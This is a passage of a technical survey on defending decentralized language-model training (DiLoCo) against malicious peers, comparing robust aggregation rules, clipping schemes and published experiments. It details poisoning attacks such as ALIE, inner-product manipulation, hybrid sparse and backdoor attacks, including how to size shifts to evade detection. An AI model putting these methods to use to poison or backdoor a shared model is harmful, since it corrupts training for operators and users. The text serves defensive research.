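Honest updates in DiLoCo may be nearly perpendicular when each peer trains on a different kind of text. If they are exactly perpendicular, the relative spread is 18 and the lowest possible κ is 1/18. Their product is exactly 1, so no aggregation rule can guarantee the right direction against even one attacker.

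Mixing turns a constant κ into at most 8b/(n − b) · (κ + 1), which is a large gain when attackers are a tiny fraction of a large group. With only 20 peers, mixing lowers the median's bound from 4.5 to 2.3 if there is one attacker, but raises it slightly, from 5.1 to 5.4, if there are two. It raises the trimmed mean's bound in both cases. These bounds describe the worst case, and Allouah and colleagues suspect that only an average-case analysis would explain why mixing helped the trimmed mean so much in their tests. An operator therefore has experimental reasons to add mixing, but no proof that it helps with 20 peers.

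### Few peers and long rounds

A round with 20 peers and H = 30 contains 600 inner steps. Krum keeps one peer's 30 steps and discards the other 570, even when every peer is honest. The median and the trimmed mean lose less. If the honest values of a parameter follow a normal distribution, the median of a large group is about as precise as the average of 64% of its members, and a mean that trims a tenth from each end is about as precise as the average of 94%. The geometric median can lose even less. In a model with billions of parameters, it almost equals the average of the honest updates if they scatter evenly in all directions around that average. It loses more when the peers' data differ, as the attack-free test on digits showed.

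An unlucky selection also has a longer effect in DiLoCo than in training where workers exchange gradients at every step, because it determines where every peer starts its next H steps rather than affecting one small step. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* stresses that a rule such as Krum has to select each good worker about equally often, or the model will neglect some of the data. With 20 peers and the 128 rounds of the original DiLoCo experiments, Krum would select each peer about six times on average, which is too few for chance differences to reliably even out.

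Even without attackers, client drift somewhat reduces DiLoCo's quality at larger H, according to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026). A rule that discards some of the peers' updates adds its own error to the error from drift.

The choice of rule also affects whose work is discarded. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, note that removing suspicious clients can leave the remaining data unbalanced, because weighting the remaining clients equally does not make up for the missing labels. In a language model, the peer that looks suspicious may be the only one training on code or on a less common language. Their method instead learns a weight for each client, but it needs two exchanges per round, which would lose some of the savings from low-communication training.

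Single-gradient defences often reduce noise by having each worker send a running average of its past gradients. Ordinary DiLoCo applies its outer momentum only after aggregation, so the pseudo-gradients reach the robust rule without this smoothing. Sarfi and colleagues describe a variant in which each worker keeps its own outer momentum and adds it to its pseudo-gradient before the exchange. They designed it for compression, but it would also give a robust rule steadier vectors to compare.

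### Computing and moving billions of parameters

Krum and nearest-neighbour mixing need the distance between every pair of updates, so their computation grows with d · n², where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of peers. *Fixing by Mixing* gives the computation as d · n · log n for the trimmed mean and d · n for the median. Twenty peers form 190 pairs, so at three operations per parameter for each pair, computing the distances takes 570 operations per parameter. Sorting the 20 values for a trimmed mean takes roughly 86 comparisons per parameter.

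| Model size | Sorting | All pairwise distances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.9 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 70 billion | 6 trillion | 40 trillion |

Both are small compared with training. A peer that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 400,000 tokens per step performs about 5 million trillion operations in a 30-step round, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is more than 100,000 times as many as it takes to compute all the distances. Infrequent exchange helps the defender because the peers run the rule only once per round.

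Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. At two bytes per parameter, 20 uncompressed updates take up 400 gigabytes for a 10-billion-parameter model and 2.8 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Reading 2.8 terabytes from a drive at 5 gigabytes per second takes more than nine minutes. A median or trimmed mean needs one pass over the data and can process each slice of the model separately. Mixing needs one pass to compute the distances and another to combine the updates.

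The geometric median uses new distances at every refinement, but these can all be computed from the 20-by-20 table of inner products that the honest trial already uses, because the median's output is always a weighted average of the submitted vectors. Only the final average requires a second pass.

Peers can also compute approximate distances from short summaries. Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2026), in *SketchGuard*, use a Count Sketch, which assigns every parameter at random to one of k cells and gives it a random sign. Each cell holds the signed sum of its parameters:

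sketch[c] = Σ s(i) · w(i), over all parameters i assigned to cell c

On average, the squared distance between two sketches equals the squared distance between the full vectors. Its relative standard error is at most √(2/k) for any model size, or about 4.5% for k = 1,000.

In SketchGuard, each node sends its neighbours a sketch of its trained model and rejects any neighbour whose sketch is too far from its own. The node downloads full models only from the neighbours it accepts, recomputes the sketches to check that they match those it received, and averages the models. On image and text classifiers with up to 6.6 million parameters, test error was within about half a percentage point of the error when the same kind of filter compared full models. With 299 neighbours, a round's computation took 0.39 seconds, compared with 0.99 and 2.14 seconds for two existing methods. The largest model in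 the timing tests had 60 million parameters.

The reported 50–70% saving in traffic comes from the filter rejecting that share of neighbours, so there would be no saving if every peer were honest. Sketches also can't reduce traffic for a median or trimmed mean, which needs every parameter from every peer. They would help Krum most, because peers could use them to select one update and download only that update in full.

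The published design also has a weakness that matters for open training. Rangwala and colleagues derive the random assignment from the model's parameter count, which everyone knows. An attacker can therefore find two parameters that share a cell and make huge changes to them that cancel out in the sketch. The sketch stays the same, and the later check passes because the sketch matches the model. Their distance guarantee holds only for vectors chosen without knowledge of the assignment. A training run could prevent this attack by drawing the random seed after all peers have uploaded their updates.

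The tolerance also needs to change, because SketchGuard scales it to the norm of the whole model. Honest DiLoCo peers start each round from the same point, so their models differ by exactly as much as their pseudo-gradients do. A pseudo-gradient's norm is normally far smaller than the model's, so a limit based on the model's norm could admit almost any pseudo-gradient.

### How many attackers to assume

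The trimmed mean, Krum and mixing all need a number of attackers in advance, which may differ from the true b. Call the assumed number b̂. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule with b̂ below b can fail without limit. If b̂ is at least b, no rule can guarantee a κ below

b̂ / (n − b − b̂)

With 20 peers and two real attackers, this minimum is 0.125 for b̂ = 2, 0.38 for b̂ = 5 and 1 for b̂ = 9. It grows with b̂ because a rule that tolerates b̂ attackers must be able to ignore any b̂ peers. If the other n − b̂ peers all send the same vector, they might be the whole honest group, so the rule has to return that vector exactly, even if some of the peers it ignores are honest.

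Chen and colleagues measured the effects of both mistakes with a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10. Sixteen clients each took 98 local steps per round when their data was similar and 49 when it was very different. Attackers sent random noise. The table shows accuracy; random guessing would give 10%.

| Assumed attackers | None real, similar data | None real, different data | Four real, similar data | Four real, different data |
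|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

Setting b̂, the assumed number of attackers, one too low ruined the training. Setting it three too high made the result less than two percentage points worse with similar data and 11 points worse with very different data. The test used many local steps, which makes it more relevant to DiLoCo than most, but the attackers sent noise, which is a crude attack. A subtler attack might do less visible harm when b̂ is too low and more harm when it is right.

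So it is better to overestimate b̂, and doing so does much less harm if the peers share their data. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest choosing b̂ by deciding how expensive a successful attack should be. In a run like Covenant-72B, b̂ = 4 means that an attacker needs at least five of the 20 places, or 40 B200 processors.

### When each round draws only some of the peers

A run with more volunteers than places might select each round's peers at random. Even if attackers are a small minority overall, they could then form a majority of one round by chance. For a share β of attackers in the pool, T rounds and a required probability p that this never happens, Allouah and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is enough to draw

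⌈ ln(4T / (1 − p)) / D ⌉ + 2

peers per round, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and D = ½ · ln(0.5/β) + ½ · ln(0.5/(1 − β)). D measures how unlikely it is for a random draw with share β to look evenly split.

For β = 10%, T = 500 and p = 99%:

1. D = ½ · ln(5) + ½ · ln(0.556) = 0.511.
2. ln(4 · 500 / 0.01) = ln(200,000) = 12.21.
3. 12.21 / 0.511 = 23.9, which rounds up to 24, and adding 2 gives 26 peers.

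Language-model runs have more rounds. Sarfi and colleagues report about 8 million tokens per inner step, H = 30 and a trillion tokens in total for the 72-billion-parameter run, or a little over 4,000 rounds. With β = 20%, D falls to 0.223, while the logarithm for 4,000 rounds rises only to 14.29, and the result is 67 peers.

| Attackers in the pool | 500 rounds | 4,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 30 |
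| 20% | 57 | 67 |

The number of peers needed depends heavily on the attackers' share and only slightly on the number of rounds. If the same run exchanged at every step, it would have 120,000 rounds and need 82 peers instead of 67. Exchanging less often gives attackers fewer chances of a lucky draw, but each lucky draw then gives them control of H steps of training.

The formula is conservative. In a test by Allouah and colleagues with 30 attackers among 150 clients and 500 rounds, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients, while the formula gives 57. Still, a sample of 20 clients is too small if 20% of the pool are attackers. In random samples of 20 from a large pool, attackers make up at least half the sample in 0.26% of rounds, or about ten rounds in 4,000. With 10% attackers, the chance of even one such round in 4,000 is about 3%.

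Keeping attackers below a majority in each round is also a low standard. With 26 clients per round and 10% attackers, Allouah and colleagues set their rule to tolerate 11, because an unlucky round might contain that many. For those numbers, the trimmed mean's bound on κ is about 62. If all peers take part in every round, b̂ only has to cover the attackers in the pool, so a run should include all peers if it can. The formula also assumes that peers are drawn uniformly at random. Covenant-72B selected them partly by score, so attackers who score well would appear more often than their share of the pool suggests.

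### Guarantees with many local steps

The 2024 theorem of Allouah and colleagues covers the median, trimmed mean, Krum and geometric median, with or without nearest-neighbour mixing, because each has a finite κ. It assumes plain gradient steps, an outer optimizer without momentum, and at most b̂ attackers in each round. It also requires a small inner learning rate, and the product of the inner and outer learning rates must be at most 1/(36LH).

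Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for peers that compute exact gradients on their own data. The error settles at no more than 90 · κ · ζ², where ζ² again measures how much the peers' data differ. The learning rate has to shrink as either H or the planned number of rounds grows.

There is less theory for the other methods. Karimireddy and colleagues prove bucketing's benefit as an average over random groupings, with one gradient per round, so the worst-case constant in the 2024 theorem does not capture it. SketchGuard's proof assumes one local gradient step and leaves a permanent error proportional to the filter's tolerance. *Bant* (2025), which weights peers by trust scores, extends its analysis to local steps, but convergence worsens in proportion to round length.

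None of these theorems covers DiLoCo's combination of AdamW and outer momentum, and no published experiment appears to test these rules against attackers on DiLoCo updates from a large language model. The case for the trimmed mean therefore rests on its per-round bound, the small share of honest work it discards, and tests with image classifiers.

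## Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

An outlier test rejects updates that lie unusually far from the others. Honest updates also differ, so the test has to allow some distance, and an attacker can stay within it. Suppose 16 honest peers each miss the true value of a parameter by about one unit, some too high and some too low. Their errors mostly cancel, so their average misses by only about a quarter of a unit. If four malicious peers all submit values one unit too low, those values are no more unusual than the honest ones, but their errors add up instead of cancelling.

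A robust rule's guarantee does not rule out these attacks, because κ limits only how far the output can lie from the honest average. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues that training depends on the update's direction. If the combined update has a negative inner product with the true gradient, the two point more than 90 degrees apart and the step makes the model worse. Gradients shrink as training converges while the noise remains, so an error that was harmless early on can later reverse the update.

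### What the malicious peers send

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, introduced the best-known hidden attack, usually shortened to ALIE. For every parameter j, each malicious peer sends

Aⱼ − z · sⱼ

where Aⱼ is the average of the honest values, sⱼ is their standard deviation and z is a number small enough to escape notice. (The original adds the deviations instead of subtracting them, which makes no difference here.) The attacker needs Aⱼ and sⱼ but doesn't have to read any honest update, because its own peers can train honestly and estimate both from their results. With four peers, such an estimate of Aⱼ is off by about half a standard deviation, which is more than the shift the attacker may be trying to hide. Even so, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, found that attackers who used only their own data did at least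 as much damage.

The same allowance can hide a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the attacker starts from the estimated average and trains on backdoor examples, with a penalty for moving far from that average. The attacker then clips every parameter to the range Aⱼ ± z · sⱼ and sends the result.

In inner-product manipulation, which Xie and colleagues proposed, the attacker sends −ε · A, the honest average A reversed and scaled by a positive number ε. They assume the attacker can see every honest update, although the formula uses only the average. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both this attack and ALIE as the honest average plus a multiple of an attack direction. That direction is the standard deviations for ALIE and the reversed average for inner-product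 manipulation.

A small ε has little effect on a plain average. With 4 malicious peers among 20 and ε = 0.1, the average keeps its direction and 78% of its length. Krum can do much worse. In an example from Xie and colleagues, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious workers all send −0.1. Each malicious value has two identical neighbours and two honest ones close by, so it gets the lowest score and Krum returns −0.1, although the honest average is 0.22.

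In the mimic attack from the seven-vector example, malicious peers copy an honest one, so they must read its update before their own deadline. No test of distance or direction can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. If 4 of 20 peers copy a fifth, a plain average gives the copied peer's work a weight of 25% and every other honest peer 5%. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) uses "mimic" for a different attack, a delayed form of inner-product manipulation in which attackers behave honestly for 50 steps and then send −2 times the honest average.

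### Counting how far they can go

ALIE chooses z by counting how many honest peers lie further out than the malicious ones. For 20 peers, of which 4 are malicious:

1. A majority of 20 is 11, so the four malicious peers need seven honest ones whose values are even lower than theirs.
2. The malicious values then take places 8 to 11 in the sorted list. The median lies halfway between the 10th and 11th values, so it equals the malicious value.
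3. Seven of the 16 honest peers are 43.75%. In a normal distribution, that share of values lies more than 0.16 standard deviations below the mean, so z is about 0.16.

With 8 malicious peers, only 3 of the 12 honest ones have to lie further out. That is 25%, and z rises to about 0.67. In general, with Φ as the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value,

Φ(z) = 1 − (⌊n/2⌋ + 1 − b) / (n − b)

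where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is the version that Özfatura and colleagues give. The 2019 preprint of Baruch and colleagues divides by n, which would give 0.39 and 1.04, but the peers further out all have to come from the n − b honest ones. With one or two malicious peers among 20, the formula gives no positive z.

These values show how far an attacker can shift the median while staying inside the honest spread. The table extends the calculation to other rules, which allow different shifts, and to attacks that work without hiding. It assumes that honest values are normally distributed and that the operator knows b. Shifts are in standard deviations.

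| Rule and attack | 4 malicious | 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Median, ALIE's z | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Median, malicious values far outside | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Trimmed mean, malicious values far outside | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| Krum, furthest vector it still selects | 1.24 | 2.38 |

Krum's limits are so wide because, in a model with many parameters, a malicious vector can lie closer to the honest updates than they lie to each other. The random parts of two honest updates are nearly perpendicular, so their squared distance is about 2, in units of the squared length of the vector of standard deviations. A malicious vector shifted by z has a squared distance of 1 + z² from each honest one, which is smaller for z below 1. Identical malicious vectors also have no distance between them. With four of them, Krum's sum of squared distances to 14 neighbours is 11 · (1 + z²) for a malicious vector and 28 for an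 honest one, so the malicious score is lower up to z = 1.24.

An experiment by Özfatura and colleagues agrees well with this estimate. They used 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, and the same calculation gives a limit of 1.25 for that setup. Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring vectors instead of picking one, accepted every malicious update at z = 1, where accuracy was 45%, and none at z = 1.5, where accuracy was 87%.

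Rejecting the malicious values does not always prevent the damage. In the same set-up, a trimmed mean removed 92.5% of the malicious values at z = 2, but accuracy still fell to 43%, from about 88% without an attack. A trimmed mean deletes the same number of values from each end, so low malicious values cause it to delete high honest ones, and the remaining honest values are too low on average. The median never returned a malicious value at z = 1 or above, but accuracy still fell to between 47% and 49%. For these two rules, staying inside the honest spread mainly helps the attacker avoid exclusion from later rounds.

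### When the shift outweighs the learning

The effect of a given z depends on how much of each update the honest peers share. The following calculation is idealized and does not come from a published experiment. Suppose every honest update has length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity c. Each update is then the sum of a common signal of length √c and a private part of length √(1 − c), with all private parts perpendicular to one another. The vector of standard deviations is about as long as a private part, so ALIE can hide a shift of length about z · √(1 − c) from the median.

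| Cosine c | Common signal | Hidden shift, 4 malicious | Hidden shift, 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The shift is longer than the signal when the cosine c is below z² / (1 + z²). For the median, this limit is 0.024 with four malicious peers and 0.31 with eight. For Krum, the limits are 0.61 and 0.85, so four malicious peers could produce a shift longer than the signal at both cosines in the table.

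A longer shift does not necessarily reverse training. ALIE lowers every parameter, while the signal raises some and lowers others, so most of the shift is perpendicular to the signal and adds useless movement without cancelling progress. An attacker who knows the signal can instead choose the sign of each parameter's shift to oppose it. If the signal's values are roughly normally distributed, about 80% of the shift's length then directly opposes the signal. At c = 0.1, eight malicious peers would reverse the update and four would cancel 38% of its progress. At c = 0.5, eight would cancel about half of the progress and four about an eighth.

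These figures apply to a single round, and an attacker can push in the same direction every round. If honest updates are nearly perpendicular, as they may have been in the early DiLoCo experiments with different data, even four malicious peers among 20 could hide a shift longer than the signal.

### Many small shifts and a few large ones

A shift of 0.16 standard deviations is almost impossible to notice in any one parameter. If an update for a model with 72 billion parameters has length 1 and c = 0.1, the honest values of a typical parameter have a standard deviation of about 3.5 millionths, and four malicious peers would shift that parameter by less than 0.6 millionths. But the length of a vector of equal shifts grows with the square root of their number. The square root of 72 billion is about 268,000, so the combined shift has length 0.15, nearly half the length of the common signal.

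An attacker can also concentrate the shift in part of the model. If Krum tolerates a shift of 1.24 standard deviations in every parameter, the attacker could instead shift only a layer with 1% of the parameters, moving each by about 12 standard deviations. A coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean would limit the effect of such large values, but Krum compares only the distances between whole vectors.

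Özfatura and colleagues built their hybrid sparse attack to evade both kinds of rule. It uses ALIE's small z for most parameters and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations for a few that the network depends on most. The attackers find these with a pruning algorithm, normally used to identify parameters a network can do without. They also include layers that pruning usually spares, such as biases. Suppose 0.5% of the parameters get the larger shift, the rest get 0.16, and all have the same standard deviation. The length of the whole shift then rises from 0.16 to 0.19 standard deviations, and the distance to a typical honest update grows by about half a per cent.

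### Damage under each rule

Özfatura and colleagues compared these attacks on ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 700,000 parameters by their count, trained on CIFAR-10. Five of the 25 clients were malicious, which gives ALIE a z of 0.25. The table shows final accuracy when all clients had similar data. Bulyan, the last rule in the table, uses Krum to select candidates and then takes their trimmed mean.

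| Rule | No attack | ALIE | Inner-product manipulation | Hybrid sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 88.0% | 45.1% | 54.5% | 35.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 87.8% | 72.8% | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 89.2% | 55.8% | 83.8% | 16.3% |
| Geometric median | 88.2% | 48.7% | 66.4% | 42.7% |
| Bulyan | 87.6% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 31.3% |

The figures are averages of three runs, which differed by 14 to 16 points for ALIE under Multi-Krum and Bulyan. The trimmed mean performed best against ALIE, probably because it averages the malicious values with honest ones, while the median can return a malicious value directly. The trimmed mean lost that advantage against the hybrid attack. When the clients' data differed, the hybrid attack reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing, under every rule in the table except the median, which kept 22.9%.

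Splitting each update into 1,000 pieces and judging the pieces separately helped against ALIE, where accuracy reached about 81%. Against the hybrid attack, accuracy was 52% to 60% when workers had similar data and about 10% when their data differed. This suggests that checking a model layer by layer is worthwhile but not sufficient.

Baruch and colleagues trained a network of about one million parameters on the same images with 51 workers. Without an attack, it reached 59.6% accuracy. With a fifth of the workers malicious and z = 1, Krum lost 66% of that accuracy, Bulyan 52%, a trimmed mean 45% and the plain average only 28%. Their z was well above the 0.28 that the corrected counting gives for a group of that size, so part of the damage came from attackers moving further from the mean than ALIE's formula allows.

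Their backdoor attack needed a z of only 0.2. With 12 of the 51 workers malicious, an image classifier trained with a trimmed mean gave the attacker's answer for 80.7% of images that had a small bright square in the corner, and one trained with Krum did so for 95.1%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell to 55.6% and 52.5% respectively, which an operator with no earlier run for comparison might not find suspicious. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked on only 7.3% of images with the square, though a stronger version on handwritten digits worked every time.

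Xie and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network trained by 25 workers, with 12 malicious workers in the median tests and 11 in the Krum tests. The median failed at every positive ε they tried. Krum failed when ε was small but worked when ε was large, because the malicious vectors then lay too far away. The attack depends more than ALIE does on having nearly half the workers be malicious, as the milder results with 5 of 25 clients show.

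Almost all of this evidence comes from training in which workers communicate frequently. In the experiments by Özfatura and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, each worker sent one vector per gradient step. Baruch and colleagues describe synchronous training but don't give a number of local steps. Only the image-classifier experiments by Allouah and colleagues clearly applied ALIE, inner-product manipulation and mimicry to updates from several local steps.

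### Leaving less room to hide

ALIE's shift is proportional to the honest standard deviation, so a defender can shrink it by making honest updates more alike. Li, Liu and Yi (2026) note in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* that noisy gradients can cause large aggregation errors even when all workers draw on the same data. Peers can reduce that noise in three main ways.

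- **Larger batches.** A batch four times as large halves the standard deviation of the noise but takes four times as much computation per step.
- **Worker momentum.** Each peer sends a running average, m ← β · m + (1 − β) · g, where g is its newest gradient. If the noise is independent from step to step, its variance falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the original. That is one nineteenth at β = 0.9, as much as a batch 19 times as large would achieve, without any extra gradients. Li and colleagues average a second time, which roughly halves the remaining variance when the averaging is slow.
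- **Variance reduction.** Each peer computes the gradient of the same batch at the old and the new parameters and uses the difference to update its running estimate. Much of the batch's noise appears in both gradients and cancels. The price is a second gradient computation per step.

None of these removes differences that come from the peers' data. Suppose the cosine between peers' updates is 0.1 and the signal stays constant over time. Under the median, eight malicious peers can outweigh the signal if the cosine is below 0.31. If the private parts of the updates are pure noise, momentum with β = 0.9 raises the cosine to 0.68, well above that threshold. If half of each private part's squared length comes from the data, the cosine rises only to 0.17, and the attack still works.

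Theoretical results support this. Bolatov and colleagues prove that with worker momentum and a server step of fixed length, every error term fades over time except one proportional to κ and the difference in data. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, prove that in the worst case no method can avoid a squared gradient error on the order of b/(n − b) times the squared difference in data. Their bound holds even though the attackers in their model cannot see honest peers' messages, so keeping those messages secret would not by itself remove the problem.

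Momentum may also be too weak in practice even when the data is similar. In experiments by Özfatura and colleagues, clients sent momentum with β = 0.9, and ALIE still cut accuracy with median aggregation almost in half. Bolatov and colleagues report better results from combining momentum with their fixed-length step. They tested the combination against ALIE with z = 1 and other attacks, on handwritten digits with 3 malicious workers among 20 and on a small character-level GPT. Their workers exchanged vectors at every step.

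In DiLoCo, momentum across rounds could reduce the noise that remains after H inner steps, but at β = 0.9 it takes roughly ten rounds to build up, or 5,000 inner steps at H = 500. A peer that has just joined an open run has no momentum history, so its honest updates would be noisier than those of established peers and harder to tell from an attack.

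## Limiting the size of each update

A malicious peer that hides within the spread of honest updates has to keep its update short. An operator can limit the length of every peer's update by shortening long ones before combining them. The table lists four operations that do this. In it, τ is a chosen limit, M is the median length of the updates in the current round, and v is a reference vector, usually the combined update of the previous round.

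| Operation | Peer i's update becomes |
|---|---|
| Clipping to a fixed length | min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ |
| Scaling to unit length | Δᵢ / ‖Δᵢ‖ |
| Scaling to the median length | (M / ‖Δᵢ‖) · Δᵢ |
| Centered clipping | v + min(1, τ / ‖Δᵢ − v‖) · (Δᵢ − v) |

Clipping does not change updates shorter than τ. Scaling to unit or median length also stretches short updates, so a peer that did little work and sent mostly noise gets full weight. One-sided median scaling avoids this by multiplying each update by min(1, M / ‖Δᵢ‖), where M is the median length. Centered clipping limits an update's distance from a reference point v rather than its length. When v = 0, this is the same as clipping to a fixed length.

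### What a limit buys under averaging

Suppose every update has length at most τ after clipping, and the peers then take a plain average. The b malicious peers contribute the sum of their updates divided by n, which has length at most bτ/n. They reach this maximum by all sending the same vector of length τ, in any direction they choose. The result can differ from the average of the honest updates alone by up to twice as much, 2bτ/n, because the malicious updates also reduce the weight of the honest ones.

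This guarantee is weaker than a finite κ. If 19 honest peers send exactly the same update and one attacker sends another, a trimmed mean returns the honest update, but a clipped average can still be off by τ/10.

In a group of 20 peers, 19 are honest and send updates of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine of 0.5. The sum of their updates has length √(19 + 19 · 18 · 0.5) = 13.8, and the average has length 0.73. The twentieth peer sends an update of length 100 in the direction exactly opposite to that average.

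| Treatment | Combined update along the honest direction | Share of the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| None | (13.8 − 100) / 20 = −4.31 | −594% |
| Clipping at τ = 5 | (13.8 − 5) / 20 = 0.44 | 61% |
| Scaling to the median length, 1 | (13.8 − 1) / 20 = 0.64 | 88% |

Without a limit, the model moves backwards by almost six honest updates. Median scaling reduces the damage to a loss of 12%. If the twentieth peer had been honest and a software fault had multiplied its update by 100, scaling would have completely corrected the error. But scaling doesn't correct an update's direction, so shifts that stay within the limit need other defences.

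The limit has to apply to each update before averaging. Bolatov and colleagues' server instead combines the updates with a robust rule and then scales the result to unit length. This scaling limits how far the model moves, but not how much any one worker influences the direction. After a plain average, it would turn the −4.31 in the example into −1, which is still a full step backwards.

### Lengths that change during training

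A fixed limit doesn't suit the whole run, because the length of honest pseudo-gradients follows the inner learning rate. In Covenant-72B, the main schedule fell from a peak of 0.00012 to 0.000012. If lengths fell in proportion, a limit that fitted the peak would be ten times too large at the end. In the 20-peer example, one attacker sending a pseudo-gradient at that limit would cancel about three quarters of the honest update, and two would reverse it. A limit set early in the warm-up would be too small later, and would cut honest pseudo-gradients to a fraction of their proper size.

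Setting the limit in advance to match the planned learning-rate schedule doesn't fully solve this. Lidin and colleagues held Covenant-72B's inner learning rate flat for 13,500 steps, or 450 rounds, because fewer peers than expected had taken part and the run needed longer to reach its token target. A limit that followed the original plan would have kept tightening while honest updates stayed the same length.

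The length of an update also depends on H. In the simple model of noise and drift, raising H from 30 to 500 would lengthen updates by a factor between 4 (if noise dominates) and 17 (if the shared signal dominates). An operator who changes H therefore has to measure update lengths again.

Unit scaling avoids stale limits but discards each update's length, which the outer optimizer uses. If every update has length 1, a tenfold decay in the inner learning rate doesn't shorten the shared model's steps unless the operator also lowers the outer learning rate. *AutoLoCo* (2026), a method that varies H during training, shows that dividing a constant pseudo-gradient by a scale ρ changes the long-run response of Nesterov momentum from η/(1 − μ) to η/(ρ(1 − μ)). Normalization had different effects in the paper's two training settings, and the paper recommends deciding task by task whether to use it.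 The current round's median length seems the safer default for pseudo-gradients, since it changes with both the learning-rate schedule and H.

Limits on total length don't protect against an attacker that concentrates its update in one layer. Covenant-72B's token embedding table has 262,208 rows of 8,192 numbers, or 2.1 billion parameters, about 3% of the model. If an honest update of length 1 is spread evenly over all parameters, the part in the embedding table has length 0.17. An attacker can send an update of length 1 that is zero outside the table, which passes any test of total length but is nearly six times as long as an honest update within the table. If the average cosine between honest updates is 0.5, reversing the whole combined update would take nine malicious peers out of 20, while reversing only the embedding table's part would take three.

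One solution is to compute a separate median for each layer and use it to scale that layer. *EDiT* (2024) already works at this level, though it is designed to address instability among honest workers with small batches. It measures the pseudo-gradient's norm for each module of the network, tracks the norm's mean and standard deviation with moving averages, removes anomalies, and then clips the averaged update. However, an honest peer with unusual data may legitimately change one layer much more than other peers do, and layer-by-layer limits will shrink its contribution to that layer.

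### How two open runs scale submissions

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, with participation open to anyone. Gauntlet scored the peers, and each average included only the top 15. But a peer could still wreck the average with one enormous update before its score fell. The team judged many of the more sophisticated robust methods too slow or too resource-intensive, and instead divided each submission by its own length.

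Each of the 15 peers therefore contributed a vector of length 1/15. Lidin and colleagues scaled the compressed updates, in the transformed form that DeMo uses, because that is what the other peers receive. They assumed that all peers trained on similar data, so the lengths of honest updates should not differ much. They report that normalization "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" and did not affect convergence in simulations where all peers cooperated, but they give no figures for either claim.

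Unit scaling did little harm in that run because the last step kept only the sign of each entry in the combined update, which discards the length anyway. Taking the signs without unit scaling would not have been enough because, as the team points out, a peer that sends a large enough vector determines the average and therefore its signs.

Covenant-72B applies the average without taking signs, so the average's length sets the step size. It scales contributions relative to their median norm, but the description doesn't make clear whether it also scales up short updates. Lidin and colleagues say the scaling is meant to stop any single participant from dominating the aggregation with an abnormally large update, and the bound of bτ/n supports this. As long as fewer than half of the selected submissions are malicious, the median can't exceed the longest honest length, so each malicious submission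 adds at most 1/n of that length to the average. However, the bound applies to each account, and one owner may hold several.

### Taking the limit from the round itself

Clipping at any constant length also removes the κ guarantee of the robust rule applied afterwards, as *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) proves. Suppose the limit is τ and all honest peers send the same vector, of length 2τ. Their spread is zero, so a robust rule has to return that vector exactly. After clipping, the rule receives the vector shortened to length τ and returns that instead. The squared error is τ², and no κ is large enough for κ times a spread of zero to bound it.

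Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping or ARC, takes its limit from the submitted updates. With b̂ as the assumed number of attackers:

1. Sort the n updates by length.
2. Compute k = ⌊2 · (b̂/n) · (n − b̂)⌋.
3. Shorten the k longest updates to the length of the next longest.
4. Pass all n updates to the robust rule.

For 20 peers and b̂ = 4, k is 6, so the six longest updates shrink to the length of the seventh. At b̂ = 9, k is 9 and the limit is close to the median length. Since k is never smaller than b̂, at least one of the k + 1 longest updates is honest, so the limit cannot exceed the length of the longest honest update. Identical honest updates stay unchanged, which removes the problem with the fixed limit.

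ARC raises a rule's κ by at most 2b̂/(n − 2b̂). With 20 peers, the increase is at most 0.11 for one attacker, 0.25 for two and 1 for five, compared with bounds on κ of 0.35, 0.84 and 4.5 for the trimmed mean alone. ARC therefore slightly weakens the worst-case guarantee, but it helped a great deal in the experiments.

The team trained image classifiers under five attacks and recorded the highest accuracy reached during training under the most damaging attack. They applied nearest-neighbour mixing before every aggregation rule. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with one malicious worker among 17.

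| Rule | Uneven data, no clipping | Uneven data, ARC | Very uneven data, no clipping | Very uneven data, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6% | 67.8% | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Geometric median | 41.2% | 67.0% | 16.0% | 60.0% |

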